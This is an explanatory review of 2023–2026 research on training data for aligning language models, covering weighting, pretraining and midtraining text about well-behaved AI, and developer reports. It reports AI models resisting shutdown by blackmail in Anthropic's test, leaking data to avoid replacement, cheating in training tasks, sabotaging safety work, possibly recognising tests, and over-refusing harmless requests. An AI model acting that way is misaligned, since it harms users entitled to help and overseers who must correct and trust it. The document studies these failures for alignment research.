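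On-policy data, which the model itself generates, helped only partly. GPT-4.1 wrote the good conversations in the mixing experiment, so they were on-policy for that model, but it still gave misaligned answers 31.2% of the time in the code-like context. Dubiński and colleagues also varied who wrote the bad examples, which were obviously false answers to trivia questions. In this test they used inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as requested, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent.

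When the instruction returned at test time, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. After training on its own answers, it showed no misalignment when given a harmless variant of the instruction or one with the opposite meaning. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Examples with written-out reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, although examples with the reasoning removed also reduced it, to 6.3%.

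These tests succeeded because the researchers knew what the bad data looked like. In another experiment, prompts that shared only a few words with the training instruction brought back the unwanted behaviour. If a model was trained on a large dataset of mixed origin, the absence of unwanted behaviour on general questions is therefore weak evidence that the trained behaviour holds up. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct remedy, which trains the model to answer the same way with a known cue as without it, but the developer has to find the cue first.

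### Narrow examples or heavy weights

These experiments show that behaviour can be brittle without upweighting. The original Llama 2 chat model failed after a harmful opening, and the models trained on mixed recipes failed when a question mentioned the sea. Both failures occurred because the training data lacked good examples for those conditions. None of the experiments changed the weight on a fixed set of aligned examples and then tested the model under new conditions.

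Aligned examples can make behaviour worse in the area they cover. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on aligned examples about gender equality, privacy or safety. In every combination of model and subject, misalignment increased on test questions about the same subject. Misalignment on other subjects changed little. The main exception was Llama-3.2-3B, whose misalignment on privacy rose to 13% after safety training. A developer who tested such a model only on general questions would miss the harm, and one who saw poor results on privacy might respond by giving the privacy examples more weight.

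Heavier weights can still add to the problem because they strengthen whatever a narrow set of examples teaches, including the preference for one opening that Huang and colleagues link to faster reversal. But the large gains in these tests came from new kinds of examples, such as refusals that begin after a harmful passage, and from protecting particular tokens. If a developer's 40 refusals all come directly after a plain English request, raising their weight from 3 to 20 doesn't train the model on the conditions in which it fails.

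## Experiments that add aligned text before fine-tuning

A fine-tuning dataset covers only a few of the situations in which people will use a model. Pretraining text covers far more, so some researchers give aligned behaviour extra weight there instead. They usually add articles, stories and reports in which an AI system behaves well, and the model learns to predict them like any other document. Developers can mix in this text from the start or add it in midtraining, a later stage that uses a smaller, more selective dataset.

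### Choosing among characters

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the main theoretical reason for adding aligned text before fine-tuning. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They argue that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters because this helps it predict their next words. Fine-tuning then selects and refines one character, the assistant. They acknowledge that several writers had proposed this idea before.

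*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls the starting point for this selection the alignment prior. It defines this as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a pretrained model draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant.

Suppose there are only two candidates for the assistant, a good character and a bad one. If fine-tuning works like updating on evidence, each training example changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

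odds after = odds before × P(answer | good character) / P(answer | bad character)

Suppose the good character starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and would refuse the embezzlement request 90% of the time, while the bad one would refuse 30% of the time. Training on one refusal triples the odds and raises the good character's probability to 43%. If extra pretraining text had raised its starting probability to 50%, the same refusal would raise it to 75%. After five refusals, the probabilities are 98% and more than 99%, so the starting point hardly matters. But both characters would answer a request for a soup recipe the same way, so training on recipes doesn't change the odds, and the prior still determines how the model behaves in high-stakes situations.

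Some evidence suggests that descriptions alone can change the character a model plays. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German without having seen examples of Pangolin doing so. In another test, Claude Opus 4 had to continue reasoning that began with words about a secret goal, and it gave the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a common example in writing about AI takeover, and fine-tuning is unlikely to have rewarded it. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, especially systems with traits that are rare in fiction, such as comfort with being switched off.

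Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the account explains. A model might have goals of its own and only play the assistant character, in which case improving that character would not be enough. They also think the strict comparison with updating on evidence is somewhat too strong. In one experiment, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids. The model continued the message with the side that meant the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1%, while its pretrained version typically gave both about equal probability. A model that only predicted the user's text should not favour either side. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could make the account less accurate, though they noticed no such decline in 2025.

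### Labels, filters and weights in pretraining

The idea of shaping behaviour in pretraining predates this account. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives on small models. Three were the two reward weightings and the filtering described earlier. The other two treat good and bad text differently without weighting either.

Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. The model learns from all the text, and the program supplies the "good" marker when the model is used. Unlikelihood training rewards the model for predicting good sentences and for giving low probability to the tokens of bad ones.

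| Objective | What happens to low-scoring text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | The model learns it behind a "bad" marker | Least undesirable content in two of three tasks, with a small cost in ability |
| Filtering | Documents with low average scores are left out | Best or second best in every task, but the largest loss of ability in two |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to avoid it | Large improvement on toxic language, slight on the other tasks |
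| Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression | It counts for less | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score over 4,096 samples to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic.

The running example suggests why labels can outperform weights. If all 100 requests are the same and 40 of the answers are refusals, giving the refusals a weight of three raises the chance of refusing to 67%. With conditional training, every answer that follows the "good" marker is a refusal, so a model that fits the data refuses every time the program supplies that marker. The model also learns what fraud advice looks like, which filtering would prevent. The drawback is that it can still produce the advice after the other marker.

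Korbak and colleagues also tested whether it is better to use the scores from the start of pretraining. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used the scores only for the rest. The model with conditional training throughout scored 0.0013 for leaks of personal information, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that switched halfway and 0.0023 for the best that switched at 90%. An automated search for harmful prompts also needed ten rounds to make the model with conditional training throughout leak as much as a fine-tuned model did after one.

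However, the models that started earlier also saw more labelled text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. None of the models became safe, since the attacks were still getting more effective after ten rounds.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues tested Turner's hypothesis about self-fulfilling misalignment by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model had only this text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining documents. The other two had the full text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

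The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned option always offers an advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated documents about similar situations, including an average of about 2,800 aligned documents per question. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety.

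| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1% of aligned text therefore did more than removing 9% of the ordinary text. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the aligned documents describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, while the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such situations.

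All four models then received the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on added aligned text and 21% for the model trained on text about misaligned AI.

A difference of 25 points after identical fine-tuning is strong evidence that earlier text can matter, but the test questions were close to what the model had read. Even the questions without matching documents came from the same generator, had the same format and covered the same kinds of risk. When Tice and colleagues instead used long fictional stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, misaligned choices fell much less. They suggest that the stories contain less information about AI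 behaviour per token, or that the other documents worked better because they resembled the questions. The aligned text made little difference to scores on general personality tests, and it did not protect models from emergent misalignment.

Models can score well without such text. With the same instruction, two public models of similar size, OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time. Those models differ from the ordinary model in many other ways, so the comparison does little to explain their low rates, but it suggests that the ordinary model was easy to improve.

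### Adding the text late

Pretraining a model again is expensive, so Tice and colleagues also tried adding aligned text to the ordinary model later in training. One version got the text only in midtraining, and another got it in an extra stage after midtraining, mixed in equal parts with ordinary text. The table covers the questions with matching documents, and its last two columns show results after SFT and DPO.

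| Aligned text added | Tokens of aligned text | Before fine-tuning | After, no instruction | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Adding the aligned text last had the largest effect before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then partly reversed this effect, from 1% to 15% without the instruction, but the result was still close to that of the model with eleven times as much aligned text. Adding the text last also looks the most practical for a developer with a finished pretrained model.

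Misaligned text also had more effect when it was added late. Adding it in midtraining or afterwards left the fine-tuned models at 42% and 43% with the instruction, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The surprising improvement to 21% occurred only when the misaligned text was present throughout.

The reduction in ability was small but not negligible. Average scores on seven tests fell from 49% to 45% when the aligned text was present throughout, and to 47% with either late addition. When the text was present throughout, the largest drops were on everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%, and easy science questions, from 85% to 74%. Each condition had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

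### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, they trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

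On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy with aligned text did best and the one with misaligned text did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The pattern did not hold in seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and willingness to remove safety checks. The copies with aligned and misaligned text had similar scores on five tests. The copy with aligned text scored better on a test of blackmail, and the one with misaligned text scored better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy with no added text on every chat test.

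In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. The copy with aligned text did best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, but worst on checking long documents.

OpenAI has no firm explanation for why text about misaligned AI sometimes helped. One hypothesis is that text about either aligned or misaligned AI makes alignment failures more familiar to the model, so it learns good behaviour from fewer examples in reinforcement learning. This would also fit the 21% that Tice and colleagues found after adding misaligned text throughout pretraining. A less welcome possibility, which OpenAI did not measure, is that training on many documents about AI safety makes a model better at recognising when it is being tested.

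### Why the results differ

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Aligned text | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 0.5 billion late | About 0.34 billion tokens after pretraining |
| Other text mixed in | Yes | No |
| Later training | SFT and DPO, with safety examples | SFT and reinforcement learning, without safety examples |
| Tests | Two-option questions and personality tests | The same two-option questions, chat and agent tasks |
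| Reasoning before the answer | Not trained for | Yes |

The two studies agree about the direction of the effect on the questions they both used. Most of their disagreement comes from tests that only OpenAI ran. OpenAI's three copies of the model differed only in the added text, and that text had less effect on tests that were less similar to it. The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is therefore how closely the tests resembled the added documents, which also fits the weak results that Tice and colleagues got with fiction.

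The amount of text is a less likely explanation, at least for the two-option questions, since half a billion tokens had a large effect on the smaller model. However, OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few. OpenAI's model also had less room to improve, because it already chose the aligned option most of the time.

Reinforcement learning may have weakened the effect too. OpenAI writes that the effects tend to disappear with reasoning training, although a clear difference remained on the two-option questions. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either follow a charter that divides the work fairly among qualified crews or choose the cheapest crews. Midtraining documents described dispatchers with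 one motive or the other. The researchers then trained the models on assignments where both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on assignments where the motives lead to different choices.

With SFT on these ambiguous assignments, documents about the charter made Gemma 4 26B follow it 34 percentage points more often than a control model did. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points. When the model did reason in writing, it often still considered the charter's ideas, sometimes quoting them word for word, but chose the cheapest crew.

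The remaining difference is timing. Unlike the 2023 experiments, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing separately from that of quantity. The researchers had a language model write short first-person comments, based on a list of principles, and inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents. They trained one model with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout 500 billion tokens of training, and another on the same comments only in the final stage.

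After identical fine-tuning, the model with early comments made risky choices about 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas unlike its training data. It scored about 14 points higher on the harder questions about the principles. With a smaller model and 100 billion tokens, these advantages were only about 4 and 7 points. Late comments worked as well as early ones, or slightly better, against jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues used a single run per condition and no reinforcement learning, so they cannot tell whether the advantage would last through the kind of training OpenAI used.

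The early comments reduced risky choices only when the fine-tuning answers were in the same voice. This is another possible reason for OpenAI's result, since training on mathematics and code does nothing to connect the assistant with the well-behaved AI systems in the documents. Minder and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with those of Tice and colleagues, who found late text nearly as effective as early text. The two studies used different tests and different kinds of text, with Minder and colleagues showing the assistant's own voice and Tice and colleagues mostly describing AI systems from outside.

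### What later training can undo

Baines and colleagues also tested how many contrary examples it takes to override the added text. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens and then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of assignments. When all the examples were ambiguous, the model followed the motive from its midtraining documents about 90% of the time. They then replaced 164 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive.

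| Midtraining documents | Measured choice | Ambiguous examples only | 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Follows the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Lowest cost | Chooses the cheapest crew | 92% | 46% |

The formula for the odds predicts this result, even though it seems to contradict the persona account. An ambiguous assignment is equally likely from either dispatcher, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If the charter dispatcher would pick the cheapest crew in 10% of the conflicting cases and the other dispatcher in 90%, each conflicting example changes the odds by a factor of nine, and all 164 change them in the same direction. The formula predicts a more complete reversal than the one that occurred.

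The models trained with and without conflicting examples described and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. The result is also a practical reason to weight fine-tuning data carefully, because a few examples that clearly distinguish good from bad motives can outweigh a very large amount of earlier text.

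Midtraining helped less with rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the midtraining documents described these two clauses without showing any dispatcher applying them. Baines and colleagues tested mainly one simple, invented task, usually with one run per condition. They expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones used in these experiments.

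Even unrelated training can erode the behaviour. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on either about 2,500 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then continued training on ordinary instructions about other subjects and measured compassion with a 26-question test.

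| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of the documents had almost disappeared after 2,500 examples, and after 5,000 the remaining difference was not significant. The initial advantage is hard to interpret because the documents supplied 5.12 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. However, the model trained on documents about animals showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after further fine-tuning.

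Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment they started from the pretrained model, and SFT on ordinary instructions still greatly reduced compassion. The quantity of text may also explain the difference, since even the late additions by Tice and colleagues were about 100 times larger.

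Starting early does not prevent this kind of loss either. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the models with early comments kept their lead on moral dilemmas, but all the models got worse. The success rate for one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model, including those with no aligned text in pretraining.

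## What developers report about their own models

The experiments described so far mostly used small models or short training runs. AI companies can study the same methods throughout the training of much larger models, and several published results in 2026.

### The blackmail test

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model works as an agent, acting through tools such as email instead of only answering a user. In one version, the model is instructed to serve American interests. It then learns from company emails that its managers have approved wiping it and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly or threaten to expose the affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

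*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the same work, attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, without tools. That had been enough for models that people mainly used for chat, but it did not carry over to agent tasks. Kutasov and colleagues argue that when safety training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

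Two results support this explanation. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off, which suggests that more of the same training would not have fixed the problem.

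### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

To reduce misaligned behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of the right behaviour in similar situations. They generated scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival system, and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it declined to do so. The average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

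Choosing the transcripts with the preference model, which scores answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was bad at evaluating such situations.

Next, they produced new answers to the same kind of scenario, this time instructing the model, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training. The model declined the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but it gave more attention to its ethical reasons in the new set. Training on the new answers reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%.

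The third kind of data put the user, rather than the AI, in the dilemma. In one example, a security specialist for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, because that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
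|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Demonstrations close to the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Demonstrations with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More demonstrations with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of demonstrations, with about 1/28 as much data. It also closed a gap between chat and agent tasks even though the advice was all chat, so the format of the earlier safety data cannot have been the only problem.

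The effect of the advice data depended heavily on the quality of the answers. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, barely below the starting point. Upweighting the unrevised answers would have given more weight to examples that taught the model very little.

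Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in an example matter more than the action. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar figures, so differences in dataset size do not explain the result. However, the extra instructions changed the amount of reasoning and also asked for openness, respect for rules and deference to humans, so part of the improvement may come from teaching those values more clearly. The datasets contained no hidden reasoning, so "reasoning" here means the explanation visible to the user.

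### Held-out tests and reinforcement learning

Training on scenarios close to a test can improve the test score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues checked this with an automated assessment that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on demonstrations close to the test did not reduce misalignment on this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score.

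Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, show the same problem. They are the only ones that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. For Haiku 4.5, that score is weak evidence of good behaviour in general, because the model was trained on similar scenarios.

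The later models' scores are better evidence, but they show only that a combination of changes worked on a large model. Anthropic changed several things between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, including documents, conversations, training tasks and rewards. Only the controlled comparisons on Sonnet 4 and smaller models can show what each change contributed. Kutasov and colleagues published prompts and described their data pipeline, but they warn that other companies may find that undocumented details matter.

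Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also tested whether the gains last through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a smaller model. The first had ordinary fine-tuning, and the second was also trained on documents about Claude's constitution. The other two were trained on the documents and then on high-quality conversations, either about avoiding harm or about Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better aligned were still better aligned afterwards.

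This experiment did not test the advice data alone, and the reinforcement learning encouraged the same behaviour as the earlier training. OpenAI, by contrast, used reinforcement learning without safety tasks and found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear. The two results are compatible if good behaviour lasts mainly when later training keeps rewarding it.

Training on documents also helped, without any change to the fine-tuning data. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary harmful requests in reinforcement learning. The model improved somewhat faster on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for answering the requests. Such additions are an easy way to vary the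 training conditions, which is needed when behaviour is brittle.

### Explaining the rule behind the examples

A set of demonstrations usually fits more than one rule. The 40 refusals in the running case fit a rule against helping with crime, but they also fit a rule against discussing embezzlement at all, which would make the model refuse the auditor. Giving the refusals extra weight strengthens both rules.

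In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) try to control, before a model sees demonstrations, which rule it will learn from them. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. The researchers first train the model on articles and other texts that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on the demonstrations.

In one experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.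 The cheese examples fit either explanation, so the difference came from the documents, as the formula for the odds of two characters would predict.

In the main experiment's tests, which were similar to the blackmail test, an agent could leak company data or endanger an employee to avoid being replaced. The spec explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, so they looked very different from the tests.

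| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misaligned | Qwen3-32B: misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples with written reasoning towards 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions then scored close to zero, so a harder test might still show a difference.

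A further comparison provides better evidence that explanations matter. Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules instead. All three used the same amount of training text. The rate at which Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action was 20% with only the rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the reasons.

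The agent tests changed the method's usual order. One of the researchers explained in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the team used models that had already learned to follow instructions, to see whether the method could improve finished models. Another commenter worried that a model with a sense of its own identity might take the training documents as a description of how its developers want it to appear, and play along.

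Explanations also lose their influence when examples contradict them. In the invented trading world of Baines and colleagues, with only ambiguous examples, the model followed its charter at about the same rate however much more the fair choice cost. With the 2% of contrary examples that overrode the documents, it followed the charter less often as the price difference grew.

### Patterns that heavy weighting would strengthen

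Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on conversations and on documents. The researchers used four tests that differed from the training data, including one in which a user with delusions tries to get a model playing a therapist to confirm them. Fine-tuning on conversations improved results on all four, though sometimes only mildly. Documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which severely damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

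One failure bears directly on upweighting. The researchers included examples in which the model asked for clarification of a vague request, to teach it not to guess what a user wants. Each example was reasonable, but there were so many that the model began to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Models trained only on refusals fail in the same way, by learning a response without learning when to give it.

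Google DeepMind built a tool to find such patterns before training. A language model reads batches of examples and lists recurring features, then a program counts how common each one is in the whole dataset. In one experiment, the researchers removed examples that opened by validating the user's emotions. The share of the model's answers with such openings fell from 26% to 20%, while its score on the delusion test stayed about the same, so the researchers could not have told from the score alone that the model had learned to open this way.

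Mixing in ordinary conversations reduced these side effects. Without those conversations, the model sometimes became worse at using tools, because the new examples contained no tool use. In an agent test, a model that can no longer use a tool can look like one that refuses to misuse it, so a lower rate of harmful actions is convincing only if the model can still do the harmless version of the task.

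The researchers also tried DPO. It made the rejected answers extremely improbable without making the preferred ones more likely, which is the risk of penalising answers a model already rarely gives. A bounded version of DPO was harder to tune and not consistently better than SFT, so they recommend SFT.

### The weights in Beam

Companies rarely disclose how much of their training data concerns safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection trained two "teacher" models, one for agent tasks and one for alignment, then combined them by training a single model to match their predictions on text that the single model had written.

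Safety examples made up 1.62% of the examples in the alignment teacher's SFT data but 0.18% of the tokens, because they were about a ninth as long as the average example. Their real weight in training is closer to 0.18% if the training program adds up the loss over each answer's tokens, and closer to 1.62% if it averages the loss.

In reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5%. They included five harmful requests for every harmless one, whereas Gupta and colleagues had alternated the two one for one. The model passed a harmful task by refusing or redirecting the request, and a harmless one by answering it. Reflection dropped tasks the model already handled reliably after SFT, so training concentrated on the remaining failures, much as individual multipliers do. The mixture as a whole favoured refusal less than the five-to-one ratio suggests, because another part of it rewarded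 helpful conversation and penalised unwarranted refusals.

In relative terms, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% during reinforcement learning, while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Combining the teachers then reversed much of this, lowering refusals by 4.4% and raising answers by 9.9%. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

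| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Finished model | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The alignment teacher over-refuses far more than the finished model does, so a developer who tuned the ratio by looking only at the teacher would have overestimated how much over-refusal users see.

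Results also depended on model size. In an early trial, Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or the method. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 20% to about 10%, while the rate of correctly handled harmful requests fell by 3.1%. The same mixture can therefore make a small model much too cautious and a large one only somewhat too cautious, which is another reason not to copy a ratio from one model to another. The 5% and the 1:5 are one company's choices for one model and have not been shown to be best.

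The report also has a formula that suggests how much SFT has to achieve when reinforcement learning follows. If a share π of the model's attempts shows some behaviour, its log-odds L change at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here g measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives, and κη is a constant for the training method. For the same g, the probability of refusing rises about 21 times as fast when refusals appear in 30% of attempts as when they appear in 1%. Upweighting refusals may therefore only need to make them common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen, rather than almost certain. Reflection used SFT this way to teach its model to admit when it does not know an answer. The model rarely did so at first, so about two thirds of the examples for this skill showed it declining to answer.

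Across 318 training runs, the gains predicted by a related formula for total reward had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. This is good support for the general approach, although those runs covered many goals besides refusal.

### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

Reinforcement learning can also teach bad behaviour that SFT examples did not cover. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on descriptions of ways to cheat in training tasks, then gave them tasks where cheating was possible. The models learned to cheat, and at about the same point they began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage it.

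In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a small share of well-chosen tasks could make a model more broadly beneficial. They replaced 5% of the model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. For comparison, they trained a second model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of compute.

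The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not used in training and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gains came from the reward and not just from the new conversations, since rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant improvement. When the 5% consisted only of conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other subjects, such as cheating on programming tasks.

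The improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals do not account for the whole gain, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. The Claude models in Anthropic's experiments could not have read about the blackmail test, since their pretraining ended before its publication, but they could still have noticed that the situation was artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this problem with 16 tests built from real users' conversations. Their model did better on 14 of them, so the gain is not confined to artificial prompts. But the average gain on the 16 tests was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The difference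 could arise because the model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, or because the two groups of tests cover different behaviour and ordinary conversations may leave less to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not rule out that recognising tests contributed to the result.
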